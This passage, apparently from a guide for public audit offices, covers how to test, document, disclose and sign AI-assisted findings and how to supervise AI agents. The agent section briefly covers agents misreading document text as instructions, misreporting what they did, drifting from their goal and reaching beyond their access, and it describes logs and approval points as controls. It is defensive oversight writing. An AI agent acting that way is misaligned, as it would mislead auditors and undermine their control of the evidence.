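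The signer should also know that someone competent reviewed the output. The FRC expects reviewers to be able to spot the likely errors, which can take specialist skills or knowledge of the audited organisation that even a senior reviewer may lack.

Finally, the evidence has to support the finding without relying on the tool's authority. The office can still use output that it has tested. For example, the estimate of 1,440 missing certificates depends partly on AI labels, but the team compared those labels with 500 files, and anyone with access to the working papers can repeat the comparison. The tool's own confidence score is not evidence of that kind. Even a very high score does not reduce responsibility for the finding, which is the point of a cartoon in ECA Journal.

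An engagement leader's statement for the insulation audit might look like this:

> **Illustration only, not an official text**
>
> The team used [tool and version] to label 8,000 payment files and to summarise 188 interview notes. I asked every team member, and I know of no other use of AI that could have changed a finding.
>
> [Name], who has audited grant schemes for six years, compared the labels with 500 files drawn at random from all regions. The tool missed 18 of the 90 missing certificates and reported 8 as missing that were there. [Name] also checked the interview summary against the notes.
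>
> Nobody has read all 8,000 files. The estimate in finding 1 rests on the comparison above. An auditor has opened every file that the report discusses individually.
>
> I am satisfied that the evidence supports findings 1 to 4, and I take responsibility for them.
>
> [Name, date]

The admission that nobody has read all the files is probably the most useful line, because the next signer can see from it what they are accepting. The shorter statement that "all AI output has been reviewed" would be false in this audit. People can fill in any standard form without thinking, but blanks for the reviewer's name and the number of errors make this a little harder.

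The auditor general's statement can be much shorter. In it, they might confirm that they have read the engagement leader's statement, that the quality reviewer has no unresolved objections, and that they take responsibility for the report. In an office where members decide together, the reporting member could sign the longer statement, and the minutes could record that the chamber received it before voting.

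### Can anyone answer for work that nobody fully checked?

A sceptic might reply that no wording can solve the underlying problem, because a person can answer for a finding only if they can explain why it is right. Nobody has read most of the 8,000 payment files, and nobody can fully explain why the model labelled a given file the way it did. The auditor general knows even less about the files than the team does. On this view, parliament can blame the auditor general for a wrong finding, but the auditor general does not know whether the finding is true when signing it.

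Senior signers have never checked everything themselves, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks they must. They rely on their staff, on engineers who value bridges and on software that adds up accounts. But when a trainee reads the payment files, someone has seen each one and can answer questions about it. An engineer can defend a valuation, and accounting software should give the same total every time. None of this applies to a file that only a language model has read, so the office needs some other reason to trust the label.

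Testing can give an auditor general a reason to sign an AI-assisted finding. The auditors may not know why the tool labelled a file as it did, but they know how often it was wrong in a random sample. The auditor general can answer for the definition, the sample and the arithmetic. This may even give the tool an advantage over people, since few offices are likely to measure how often their staff misread files.

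However, a test that supports a total may not support a claim about one person. In the test, 8 of the 80 files that the tool flagged did have a certificate. If a court of accounts ordered an official to repay all 1,280 flagged payments, it would probably be wrong about roughly 128 of them. Someone has to open each file before the court holds anyone liable for it.

Other uses are hard to test because there is usually no set of known answers to compare with the model's. For example, an auditor might ask a model which of two witnesses is lying, or why a ministry ignored a warning. An office can bar staff from basing findings on such answers but let them use the answers as leads. The FRC doesn't go as far, and treats the possibility that reviewers may not reliably catch errors as a reason for firms to consider stricter rules on how staff use the tool. A public audit office has a stronger case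 for a ban because its findings can damage someone's reputation or career.

The ban shouldn't cover everything that people haven't read in full. The FRC points out that it may be right to accept a greater risk of errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. An AI tool that fails to flag one in five missing certificates, but searches all 8,000 files, might find a cluster of suspicious payments that auditors would never see if they read only 200 files, even perfectly.

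An auditor general can't honestly sign a finding that rests on untested AI output, or sign one without knowing that the team used AI. But they can honestly sign an estimate whose error the team has measured, as long as the report doesn't present it as an exact count.

### Where the comparison with a junior colleague fails

Jorg Petrovič, the ECA member who leads on its AI strategy, told ECA Journal that an AI "junior auditor" could work around the clock on simple checks that auditors used to delegate to trainees. The comparison helps if it reminds engagement leaders to give clear instructions and review the work, but a leader who reviews AI output exactly as they would a trainee's work will miss things.

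A trainee who counted a certificate as missing can usually say what they saw in the file, or admit that they don't remember. A model that labels a certificate as missing can also produce an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the label. Asking again may not help either. In ECA Journal, Daniela Hristova of the ECA reports asking four language models to write an article, with sources, on the future of public audit. All four articles looked convincing, but the share of sources she could confirm ranged from all to none. One model cited a real ECA report under an invented title. When she gave one of the models the same prompt again, it wrote a different article with similar problems.

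Reviewers also learn to spot signs that a trainee is struggling, such as a vague paragraph or a missing reference, but AI writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. A trainee also brings common sense. Fossati writes in ECA Journal that for an AI agent "nothing is obvious", so auditors have to spell out professional knowledge they normally take for granted. A trainee who couldn't read the handwritten certificates in the late region would probably have asked someone about them.

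A fault in a shared AI tool can affect every team that uses it, whereas a trainee's misunderstanding usually affects one audit. A supplier's update can also introduce new faults overnight. But an office can test a tool on 500 files before using it on real audits, which it is unlikely to do with a new recruit.

A trainee is also bound by the code of ethics, can object to an unfair conclusion, and may one day lead audits. Accountancy Europe warns that automation could affect how junior auditors develop the judgement they need for senior roles. If AI takes over the simple checks, some future engagement leaders may sign off on work they have never done themselves. An office could reduce this risk by having trainees label the test files by hand, alongside an experienced auditor. Someone has to label the files anyway, and the trainees would learn to recognise a bad certificate.

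## Recording and disclosing the use of AI

A signature shows readers who is responsible for a finding, but not what AI contributed to it. An auditor who opens the insulation file three years from now needs enough detail to follow the work and judge whether the team checked it properly. The ministry needs to know how the team reached any result that counts against it, so it can point out mistakes before publication. Members of parliament must decide how far to rely on a finding when they question a minister, and whether the office has its use of AI under control. Members of the public may want to know whether a machine has read their personal details, which in this audit could be in any of the 8,000 payment files.

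One document can't serve all these readers. Most citizens would learn little from a full log of prompts, which might also expose a witness, and a general statement on the office's website wouldn't help the next reviewer.

### What belongs in the working papers

To meet ISSAI 100's test that an outside auditor can follow the work, the file for an AI-assisted audit should show the purpose, the tool and its version, the inputs, the instructions, the output, the checks, any corrections and who reviewed it all. A completed entry for the insulation audit might look like this:

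| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find payments without an inspector's certificate. Supports finding 1. |
| Tool and version | [Tool, version], which the office has approved for this use. Run on 16 March. |
| Inputs | 8,000 payment files from the ministry. [Name] matched them to the payment ledger and found none missing. Copies in folder 4.1. |
| Instructions | Third version, in full in folder 4.2. A certificate counts as missing if it has no signature or its date is later than the payment. The first two versions overlooked missing signatures. |
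| Output | One label per file: 1,280 missing, 6,720 present. Unedited table in folder 4.3. |
| Checks | [Name] labelled 500 random files from all regions by hand. The team had not used these files to write the instructions. The tool missed 18 of 90 missing certificates and reported 8 missing that were there. In a second run on the same files, 6 labels changed. |
| Corrections | The report gives an estimate of 1,440, with a margin of about 160, instead of the tool's count. Calculation in folder 4.4. |
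| Reviewer | [Name], engagement leader, 2 April. Asked why one region had so few certificates. Answer in folder 4.5. |

Teams can easily omit earlier instructions to the AI from their records. If a team tried ten wordings and kept the one that led the AI to flag the most certificates as missing, its result would be biased, and nobody could tell from the final wording alone. *AI in audit* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council's guidance for private audit firms, lets teams use professional judgement to decide whether to document every run or only the last. An audit office could at least require teams to record the number of attempts and the reason for each change.

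The guidance divides records between the audit file and a central archive. The file holds what is specific to the audit, such as the prompts, the data and what the team did with the output. The archive records how the tool works, how the firm tested it, and when the firm approved and retired each version. The file doesn't need the version number if the software allows only the latest approved version. Using a central archive saves a lot of copying, but the office must keep the central records for as long as the audit files that depend on them.

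When auditors correct an AI tool's results, they should record their reasoning as well as the correction. In the Financial Reporting Council's hypothetical example, an AI tool flags a group of journal entries at a retailer because their values are unusual for entries with that description. The auditors find that the values are correct, but that someone had mislabelled the similar entries that the tool did not flag. The transactions are genuine, so the team finds no fraud. If it recorded only that result, a later reviewer would not learn that the tool had flagged the normal entries and missed the mislabelled ones. The team therefore documents its reasoning, including why it thinks the wrong descriptions are confined to those entries.

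Too much documentation also takes time away from checking. The guidance suggests that a shorter record may be enough if a team uses a language model for research and checks all its output against the cited sources. That is reasonable if the team uses only the statements it has checked. If the team also relies on the search to show there was nothing else to find, the file should still contain the question and the model's full answer.

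### Why the same prompt may give a different answer

A later reviewer who enters the same prompt often won't get the same AI result, partly because language models generate text with some randomness. A setting called temperature affects how random the output is, according to the FRC's 2026 guidance, but many office assistants don't show it to users.

The model may also have changed. Some suppliers update their tools continuously without version numbers that a customer can identify. In that case the office can record the date of the run and periodically test the tool on a set of files with known answers to see whether the results have changed.

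The prompt an auditor types may be only part of what the model receives. Many tools add hidden instructions and search for documents before answering. If the tool searches the office's folders, a reviewer who repeats the prompt may get a different answer because a colleague has since added a document, or because the reviewer has access to different folders from the auditor.

The team therefore has to save the output when it receives it. A second run can still test stability if the team compares the results file by file. In the sample entry, 6 of 500 labels (1.2 per cent) changed. At that rate, about 96 of the 8,000 files would get a different label. If 48 labels changed in each direction, the total would still be 1,280 and the tool would look consistent. Even identical labels can be wrong, since a tool that can't read handwriting may fail the same way every time.

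A reviewer who has the file can repeat the check by opening the 500 payment files, looking for the certificates and comparing the results with the saved labels.

### Planning records and provenance records

ANAO's rule that teams document AI use in audit planning is useful because it makes them state their purpose before they see the results. But the plan may not match what they do, since a team that planned to summarise interviews with Copilot may end up using it to sort payment files. Before signing, the engagement leader should compare the plan with the entries recording actual AI use and ask about any differences.

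The GAO plans a framework for provenance records, which document the data, processing steps and systems behind an output. Under the framework, the people who approve a use case will review this documentation, which will be compulsory for any AI system that informs published products, findings or recommendations. The documentation will also follow the US National Archives' standards on recordkeeping, metadata and the management of records over their lifetime. As of August 2026, the GAO had not yet created the framework.

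The wording is broad enough to cover a tool that only finds passages for auditors to read, because such a tool still informs a finding. A team therefore couldn't skip the record by arguing that the tool played a minor part. With such a record, a reviewer who notices a strange average could trace it to the step where software turned blank cells into zeros.

However, the items the GAO lists concern data and systems, not the prompt, the human check or the reviewer's name. A label could therefore have a flawless provenance record even if nobody had compared it with the payment file. An office that adopts provenance records should attach them to an entry like the one above.

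### Telling the auditee

The European Court of Auditors has committed to telling auditees about its use of AI for data analysis "whenever necessary", to ensure transparency and foster trust. It doesn't explain when disclosure is necessary. A generous reading of the phrase covers every audit where AI is used on an auditee's data, but a busy team could read it as covering almost none.

An office could make the commitment firmer by naming two occasions when it will tell the auditee about its use of AI. The first is the opening meeting, where the team already agrees on data access. If the ministry learns then that an AI tool will process its files, it can warn the team about any that contain medical details or are classified. The ECA wants its data classification to be consistent with its auditees', which is easier if they talk before the files are uploaded. The second is when the team sends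 a draft finding that depends on AI output, because the ministry can't properly respond to a figure without knowing where it came from.

The UK's NAO plans to share details of its approach to governance and responsible use of AI with the bodies it audits. This is helpful background, but a ministry facing a finding about missing certificates needs details of the test that produced it.

An office should limit what it shares. If a tool looks for payments split to stay below an approval threshold, telling the ministry the exact pattern during the audit could help someone hide the evidence. The office can explain the test when it presents the draft finding. It should also withhold anything that would identify a witness or reveal another auditee's data.

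### How an auditee can contest an AI-assisted finding

Auditees usually get a chance to comment on findings before publication, and the use of AI shouldn't weaken that opportunity. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), an audit of how that Australian state's government uses AI, is a good example of ordinary practice. The auditors validated their data methods and analysis "progressively with the departments". Under the state's audit law, the Queensland Audit Office then sent the report to three ministers and three department heads for comment. An error in the method is much easier to fix at the earlier stage, before the auditors have based a finding on it.

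In the insulation audit, the ministry should receive the definition of a missing certificate, the list of 1,280 files that the tool flagged, the list of 500 hand-checked files with their labels, the tool's error rates and the calculation behind the estimate of 1,440. It can then dispute the data, the definition, a particular label or the arithmetic.

Suppose the ministry opens all 1,280 flagged files, finds certificates in 128 of them and asks the auditors to subtract 128 from the estimate. The auditors should refuse, because the estimate already allows for about 128 wrong flags. The ministry's search confirms that calculation, and subtracting the files would remove them twice.

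The result would change if the ministry showed that one region kept its certificates in a separate system, and produced valid certificates for 20 of the 90 files that the auditors had labelled by hand as missing a certificate. Both the tool and the auditors would then have been working from incomplete files. The number of missing certificates in the sample of 500 would fall to 70, or 14 per cent, and the estimate for all 8,000 would fall to 1,120. The team should also ask whether any other region has a separate system.

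In either case, the office has to answer with evidence examined by a person. Running the tool again and reporting the same label doesn't answer the challenge, because the ministry is disputing the tool's reading. If nobody can defend a label from the payment file itself, the team should drop that case. Someone who didn't run the tool, such as the quality reviewer, should settle any remaining disputes. The audit file should contain the challenge, the reply and any change to the finding.

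The ministry may also need more time than usual. An AI tool might label 8,000 files in an afternoon, but officials who want to contest the result may have to search regional archives by hand. If an office uses AI to make more accusations but doesn't extend the deadline for replies, it weakens the right of reply in practice. Small auditees will find it hardest to respond. A village council can't be expected to argue about sampling error, so the auditors could send it the cases that concern it and ask for the certificates.

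### What parliament and the public can find out

Offices have published more about their use of AI in general than about its part in particular reports. The GAO and ANAO documents compare as follows:

| Document | What it discloses or asks for | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GAO strategy, August 2026 | AI-generated content that informs audit work must be disclosed | To whom, where and in how much detail |
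| GAO use-case list, March 2026 | Ten uses, with their purpose, potential benefits, techniques and stage of development | Which reports relied on them and how often they were wrong |
| ANAO transparency statement, June 2026 | Four applications that include AI, the rules for using them and the officials responsible | Which audits used them |
| ANAO guideline, October 2024 | Staff should make clear when generative AI informs the office's activities, and consider marking briefings and official communications | Whether the same advice applies to approved tools such as Copilot |

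The GAO has the strongest rule because its wording, "must be disclosed", makes disclosure mandatory. The GAO's public web page has nearly the same passage, though it mentions only human review and grounding. The page may just be an older draft that someone forgot to update, but the GAO should fix it because staff and members of Congress could read it without learning that disclosure is required.

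The GAO lists ten uses of AI, five of which were operational in March 2026. These include a tool that searches audit findings on bodies that receive federal money and another that finds laws requiring the GAO to carry out an audit. Three other uses were prototypes and two were concepts. One of the prototypes is meant to match the GAO's reports to the interests of individual members of Congress, who might well want to know about it. The list has a column for potential benefits but none for risks or known errors.

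ANAO's statement has a similar gap, because a reader can't tell from it whether any audit has used AI. It describes the domain of ANAO's AI use as "Corporate and enabling" but also sets out rules for AI in audits. The 2024 advice on marking documents wouldn't have filled the gap, because it covered only public tools, which staff couldn't use with audit information.

Statements about an office as a whole can also be hard to reconcile. In the National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026), the executive director for financial audit, Kate Mathers, calls piloting Microsoft 365 Copilot "our first practical step". According to Du, the auditor general, Gareth Davies, had told INTOSAI's congress nine months earlier that generative AI tools were helping to review board minutes. Both statements could be right if the earlier tools were small or separate projects. But a member of parliament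 could not learn from either one which of the year's 413 audit certificates involved AI.

Parliament needs information about both individual findings and the audit office's overall use of AI. In the UK, the Committee of Public Accounts bases most of its inquiries on National Audit Office (NAO) reports, so it needs to know how AI affected a specific finding. The Public Accounts Commission, which oversees the NAO and took evidence on the quality of its financial audits in December 2025, is well placed to ask how many AI errors reached a published report and whether the office has withdrawn any tools. In the US, the GAO's chief technology officer will report annually to an internal board on what the agency is achieving and learning with AI. The GAO could send a version to Congress with little extra work.

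Published audit reports that state how the auditors used generative AI are hard to find, though some may exist. The Dutch auditors who relied heavily on AI in their energy audit described this in a journal article, but the methods annex of their report doesn't mention it. The methods appendix of the Queensland Audit Office's report covers interviews, documents, data analysis and outside experts, but not whether the auditors used AI themselves. They may not have used any, but a sentence saying so would have made that clear and been especially welcome in a report about the ethics of AI.

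There are clearer labels outside audit reports. The European Court of Auditors (2026) labelled a piece in its journal an "AI-assisted article, reviewed by" a named member of staff, Daniela Hristova. The web version of the Financial Reporting Council's 2025 guidance, which an AI tool converted from a PDF, carries a blunter notice: "No human verification has been conducted of the converted content." It directs readers to the original for the official text. This is a good notice because readers learn exactly what nobody has checked and where to find a reliable version. An audit office couldn't publish a finding on those terms, but it could be just as specific:

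> **Illustration only, not an official text**
>
> We used a language model to sort 8,000 payment files. Auditors checked 500 of them by hand and adjusted the total for the tool's errors. We estimate that 1,440 certificates were missing, and the true number is probably within 160 of that. We also used AI to summarise interviews, and an auditor checked the summary against the notes.

### Every use, or only those that affect a finding?

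The case for disclosing every use of AI is that otherwise the people who decide which uses are important enough to disclose are the ones whom disclosure might embarrass. A team may not think translation worth mentioning, even if the tool changed the meaning of the rule on which a finding rests. A duty to disclose every use makes such omissions less likely.

A rule requiring audit offices to disclose any use of AI would soon produce a standard sentence in every report. Word processors and PDF readers now include AI features, so almost any report would have to say that its authors "may have used AI". Readers would learn nothing from this sentence and would probably stop noticing it, even in a report where AI had labelled all the evidence. The EU AI Act doesn't settle the matter for European offices, since its disclosure rule should not normally apply to audit reports.

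A published report should disclose any use of AI that could have changed a finding, and the office can cover other uses in a general list on its website. To limit self-serving judgements about what to disclose, the office could require disclosure by default when AI is used to search, sort, translate or analyse evidence, or to draft findings. An engagement leader who wanted to leave out one of these uses would have to record the reason, and the quality reviewer could overrule the decision.

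It is unclear whether disclosure makes readers trust a report more. The NAO and the European Court of Auditors both link openness to trust in their strategies, but neither cites evidence for the link. Disclosure could easily reduce trust if readers take any mention of AI as a sign of careless work. An office might then be tempted to describe its use of AI as vaguely as possible, particularly one like the GAO, which has promised to pursue only AI uses that enhance its reputation.

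A good note on the use of AI would lower readers' confidence in a finding when the checks were weak and leave it intact when they were sound, so more trust is the wrong aim. Readers who learn that a tool failed to detect one in five missing certificates ought to be a little more cautious about the total, but they have a reason to accept it if they also learn that auditors measured and corrected for those errors. An office could test whether its notes work this way by giving groups of readers the same finding with different descriptions of the AI's role and the checks.

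## Supervising AI agents that carry out audit steps

With an ordinary AI tool, an auditor sets one task, checks the output and decides what to do next. An AI agent takes over some of those decisions, planning and carrying out several steps with software tools to reach a set goal. For example, an auditor could ask an agent to find payments that a ministry made too early and receive a draft observation an hour later. The engagement leader is still responsible for the result, but nobody on the team will know what the agent did to produce the draft unless the office arranges for people to see it.

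### How an agent runs audit procedures

According to Willig and Schreyer, two Swiss auditors, an agent combines planning, memory and tools. It plans by breaking a large task into smaller ones and revising later steps based on earlier results. Its short-term memory holds what it needs for the current task, and its long-term memory keeps information for later tasks. Its tools are other programs it can run, for example to query a database.

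Auditors already have many computer-aided audit tools, which have existed since about the 1960s. They include routines that draw samples, look for unusual entries and check that one person didn't both request and approve a payment. Normally an auditor chooses each routine, adjusts its settings, runs it and combines the results with those from other routines. Willig and Schreyer propose describing the routines in a form that software can read, so that an agent can choose and run them. The auditor would still define the task and its scope, and evaluate the results.

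This is safer than having a language model do all the work. The FRC points out that language models are often weak at calculation, whereas an established routine should add up 8,000 payments correctly every time. But the model still chooses the routine and its settings, and the answer will be wrong if it runs the routine on the wrong year's data.

The agent also needs a way to call the routines. Willig and Schreyer suggest the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An office describes each tool once in a standard form instead of building a separate connection between every AI system and every database. An agent can then look up the available tools, ask for one to run and receive the output. The Swiss financial industry group SFTI already calls MCP a de facto standard in a 2026 white paper.

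With MCP, the office defines which tools exist, what they do and when an agent may use them. For example, it could allow a search for unusual entries only after an auditor has confirmed that the data are complete. However, MCP only standardises communication, so the office still has to program the system to refuse a search that comes too early.

A common interface could also help audit offices share tools. Willig and Schreyer expect that one team could adapt another's control test without deep technical expertise. This would help small offices, but staff without that expertise might not notice if a borrowed test assumes, for example, that every payment has two approvers. They should try the test on their own files before relying on it.

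### How errors pass from one step to the next

Suppose an agent has to find insulation payments that the ministry made before an inspector certified the work. One regional office writes dates with the day first, but the extraction routine reads the month first, so it reads a certificate dated 05/03 (5 March) as 3 May. It reads the payment date, 20 March, correctly because there is no twentieth month. The certificate therefore appears to have been issued six weeks after the payment.

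The next routine reports a breach, another ranks the region as the worst in the country, and the language model drafts a sentence about poor supervision there. Only the first step went wrong, so a reviewer who compares the draft with the agent's table will find that they agree. The reviewer has to open the certificates to find the mistake.

The FRC uses the term amplification for a small error that grows as later steps process it. Information can also become distorted even when every step works as it should. An official's remark that "a few certificates came late last winter" might become "certificates came late" in a summary and "late certification was common" in the draft.

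An agent can also manage the work badly. The FRC warns that the model in charge may overlook part of the goal, design an unsuitable programme of work, or attribute a conclusion to a tool that never produced it. On a long task, the goal may change, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once and may shorten its instructions to make room. For example, "payments made before certification" could become "payments without certification", and the agent would then miss payments that were certified late. One remedy is to store the original goal separately and check the final output against it.

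Small error rates add up over several steps. If each of five steps handles 95 per cent of files correctly, and the errors are independent, only about 77 per cent of files will be free of errors (0.95 to the power of 5). Real errors are rarely independent, because the date error affects many files from one region at once, and a later step sometimes catches an earlier mistake. The office therefore has to test the whole chain as well as each tool.

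### What the Swiss office has tried

In their April 2026 article, Willig and Schreyer mention "early experiments" with agents at the Swiss Federal Audit Office, but they don't say which tools the office tried, in how many audits, or how often the agents were wrong. Their detailed examples are proposals in which an agent could prepare a briefing before fieldwork, search journal entries (23 are high-risk in the example) and draft a report. In the reporting example, an agent turns six findings and four recommendations into a summary in four languages.

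The Swiss Federal Audit Office has been exploring AI agents since at least June 2025, when it outlined in *A novel digital audit workforce* (2025) how agents work and what they might do for auditors. *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) draws on the office's early experience and cites an estimate by the "Big Four" accounting firms that agents will contribute 20 to 30 per cent of a typical financial audit by 2029. Those firms have a commercial interest in agents, and the estimate doesn't cover performance audits.

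The safeguards in the April article are sensible, but it includes no results to show how well they work.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Willig and Schreyer recommend starting with a single tool, such as a search of a document repository, so that the team can judge the output under controlled conditions. The office can then add tools that extract data or apply rules, which would let the agent compare figures in a document with a financial table. The agent would only later run a whole chain of steps, from analysing transactions to preparing a summary for the auditor.

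The article doesn't specify how good the results must be before the agent gets another tool. The office should decide this in advance, as it would for any pilot. According to the FRC, when private firms release a tool to a few teams before full approval, those teams often also carry out the usual procedure in full. Doing both is expensive, but it gives the office something to compare the agent's work with.

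Willig and Schreyer also want agents to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In the insulation audit, the agent would need a read-only copy of the payment files, the payment ledger and a few routines, but not email or the files of other audits. The office should also restrict the agent's long-term memory, because details from one ministry's audit might otherwise appear in another's.

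Least privilege also limits the damage if the model wrongly treats text in an auditee's document as an instruction, because an agent that can only read files can't send them to anyone.

An agent should use only tools on an approved list, but the office also needs to consider what those tools can do together. A database reader and a web search may be harmless separately, but an agent with both could put a witness's name into a search engine.

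General-purpose agents can have much wider access. Willig and Schreyer give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects to everyday applications. Within days of its release, it gained over 100,000 stars, a sign of user approval, on the software site GitHub. Some auditors will probably want to try such a program, and on an office laptop it might be able to open everything its user can. The office's rules on unapproved tools should therefore mention agents by name.

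The fourth safeguard is a log of every tool the agent runs. Each entry needs much the same details as the working papers, plus the settings and the name of anyone who approved the step. The system that runs the tools should write the log, because a language model's account of what it did may be wrong. In the date example, a reviewer could find 3 May in the log and compare it with the certificate. But logging doesn't prevent errors, and a log with thousands of entries is of little use if nobody reads it.

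That is why Willig and Schreyer also call for independent review of what agents do, though they don't specify who should carry it out. The quality reviewer would be a good choice, with help from a technical colleague who didn't set up the agent. They could take ten payments that the agent flagged and ten that it didn't, and follow each one through the log from the original file to the result. Auditors already do this with ministries' payment systems. The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work, which may catch some errors, but a person should still do the independent review.

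### Where people should approve the work

The FRC distinguishes review of an agent's final output from oversight while it is working. Oversight takes place at control points, where a person checks an intermediate result, authorises an action or chooses the next step. The agent might stop when a result is ready, before it takes a certain kind of action, or after a set time. The FRC leaves the choice to each firm. The insulation audit could have five such points:

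| Approval point | What the auditor decides | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the agent opens any files | Whether it answers the question, with the right definition, period and tools | The agent does careful work on the wrong question |
| The extracted data, before any tests | Whether the data are complete and the software has read them correctly | The date error affects every later step |
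| The flagged payments, before the agent looks for causes | Which breaches are real, and whether the tool misses too many | The draft explains a problem that doesn't exist |
| Any message or change outside the agent's workspace | Whether to allow it | The ministry learns what the auditors suspect, or the agent overwrites evidence |
| The draft observation, before it enters the draft report | Whether the evidence supports the rule, facts, cause and effect | An unsupported accusation goes to the ministry as the office's view |

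A mistake in the agent's plan is the easiest to fix because the agent hasn't done anything yet. The auditor should personally write the definition of a breach and compare the agent's plan with the audit plan. Otherwise, the auditor can easily approve a sensible list of steps without noticing that it ignores late certificates.

Before approving the extracted data, the auditor can compare the number and total value of the payments with the ledger. This wouldn't reveal the date error, since no payment is missing, so the auditor should also open a few files from each region and compare them with the extracted data.

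Checking the payments the agent flagged takes the longest because the team also has to test a sample of the payments it didn't flag. An auditor who has already read a persuasive explanation of why certificates came late may be less likely to check whether they were late. A busy team that prefers to check everything together after the agent finishes the draft runs this risk.

The agent should never send an email without approval, because nobody can take it back once the ministry has read it. Not giving the agent access to email would be simpler.

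If the agent also translates the draft, as in the Swiss example, the auditor should approve the text before translation. Otherwise the team may have to correct the same mistake in four languages.

Approval can itself introduce errors. The FRC warns that an auditor may make a poor decision at a control point because they don't understand the task, lack technical knowledge or trust the machine too readily. A "Continue" button alone gives them little help, so the screen should also show the original request, the definition, the number of records and some examples to open. The auditor should also be able to send the work back with a correction.

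### What the ECA and the GAO plan

The European Court of Auditors expects to move from assistants that help individuals to agents that carry out predefined tasks under human supervision. Its examples include checking documents for consistency, preparing and structuring them, and monitoring an audit's progress. These are good first tasks for agents because an auditor can usually check the results easily.

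The ECA is also considering agents that find, extract and categorise evidence from large collections of documents. This work is harder to define in advance because where the agent looks next depends on what it has already found. Evidence the agent has missed is also hard to spot, so the ECA should define how the agent searches as well as its goal.

The ECA also wants to regroup the questions in its audit checklists so that it can divide the work between AI and auditors. This could make supervision easier, because each handover would be a natural approval point. In its strategy, the ECA recognises that agents will need new controls, but it doesn't set out approval points and leaves specific projects to annual work programmes.

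In the one sentence of its strategy about agents, the GAO says it will continue its work on "agent-based platforms" and respond with purpose-built tools for use across the agency. A purpose-built tool is fairly easy to supervise because the office can set most of its steps in advance and test them. If a platform lets teams assemble their own agents, the GAO will also have to decide who may do so and which tools they may connect.

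The GAO's general rules on pilots, human review, grounding and disclosure should cover agents too. But the GAO approves AI by use case, and an agent might combine approved tools for a purpose that nobody proposed. The GAO could prevent this by listing the agent's tools in each approval, so that its AI Council would have to review the approval again before a tool was added.

### Approving every step or only the exceptions

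A person who approves every step can stop an error before it spreads. This works well for a short task or a new agent. But if the agent runs three tools on each of the 8,000 payment files, there are 24,000 steps to approve. At one minute each, this would take 400 hours, half the time needed to check the files by hand. At ten seconds each, it would take about 67 hours, but hardly anyone can judge a certificate that quickly. The auditor would soon approve everything out of habit, and the engagement leader might take the 24,000 recorded approvals as proof of careful checking.

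Under supervision by exception, the agent continues unless something triggers a human check. The contract-review tool in the FRC's example works this way, triggering a check when it is uncertain. But people designed that tool's whole workflow and wrote its prompts, so the example is weak support for giving the same freedom to an agent that plans its own work. A check triggered by uncertainty also wouldn't have caught the date error, because 3 May is a valid date.

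Fixed rules outside the language model are more dependable. The system could stop the agent if the payments don't match the ledger, one region's breach rate is more than twice the average, a payment exceeds a set amount, or the agent tries to use a tool that isn't in the approved plan. The rule on regional rates might well have caught the date error, even if nobody had thought about date formats. It wouldn't catch an error that affected every region equally, so auditors should also check a random sample of the cases that triggered no rule.

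Most audits will need both approaches. The auditor should always approve the plan, the extracted data, the flagged payments, the draft and anything that leaves the agent's workspace. Between those points, the agent can work through the 8,000 files without interruption while the auditors deal with the exceptions and the sample.

An office may be able to relax these controls for tasks where an agent has done well in tests. A low rate of rejected approval requests isn't enough to justify this, because careless reviewers also reject few requests. The office should return to closer supervision whenever the supplier changes the model or the agent gets a new tool.

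## Protecting the audit office's independence

An audit office can have good rules for approving, checking and logging AI use while someone else runs the tool. That operator may be able to read what auditors type, change how the model answers or switch it off. How much this matters depends on whether the operator is a company, another public body or a ministry the office is about to criticise.

### What the Lima and Mexico declarations require

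INTOSAI's members adopted the *Lima Declaration* in 1977 and the *Mexico Declaration* in 2007. Neither mentions AI, but several of their principles are directly relevant to it.

The Mexico Declaration holds that audit offices should be free from direction by the legislature or the executive when they choose, plan, carry out and report audits, and when they manage their own offices. A ministry that decides which AI tools auditors may use is arguably managing part of the office. The declaration makes an exception for laws the legislature has enacted, so an audit office has weaker grounds for objecting to a privacy act than to a ministry's circular.

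Auditors also need "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to documents and information. Direct access may matter more now than it did in 2007. A ministry could offer auditors a chatbot that answers questions about its archive, which would help them find files. But if the ministry offered the chatbot instead of the files, its own software would determine what the auditors saw.

Audit offices are free to decide what to include in their reports and, unless the law sets a date, when to publish them. An AI outage in the week before publication could delay a report, and a content filter that blocks the summary of a witness's account of violence could leave a gap in it.

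Finally, offices need adequate money, staff and equipment, and the executive should not control access to them. An office that lacks resources may appeal directly to the legislature. Free use of a ministry's AI platform may ease a tight budget, but the executive can take it away.

The Lima Declaration acknowledges that no state body can be absolutely independent. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) presents its detailed provisions as an ideal, and its preamble says that no audit office meets them all. The Lima Declaration also requires audit methods to keep up with science and technology, so an office can't refuse to use AI indefinitely to protect its independence.

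### Using a platform that an auditee runs

If the insulation team uses a chatbot that the ministry hosts for the whole government, the ministry's administrators may be able to read the team's questions. Encrypting stored files may not prevent this, because the model has to process readable text, and whoever controls the running machine may be able to see it. Even without reading anything, the administrators could notice that the audit office had put 8,000 files through the system on a Tuesday.

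They could also change the chatbot's hidden instructions or take it offline for maintenance at a bad moment, without meaning any harm. An auditor general who needs goodwill from the ministry to keep the service may hesitate to criticise the ministry's computing budget. The Lima Declaration sets out the general principle that audit staff must not depend on the organisations they audit.

The European Court of Auditors plans to work with the European Commission, one of its main auditees, to tailor the Commission's AI tools to the Court's needs. The Court will explore whether those tools can connect securely to its internal knowledge bases, and its translators may seek machine-to-machine access to some of the tools. This collaboration makes sense because the Commission is already developing the tools and the two institutions work with many of the same documents and languages.

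The ECA intends to set its own functional and security requirements and to keep a separate library of prompts. These precautions are useful, but a separate library doesn't stop the Commission's administrators from reading the conversations. The ECA should settle who can read the conversations before it connects anything that contains unpublished findings.

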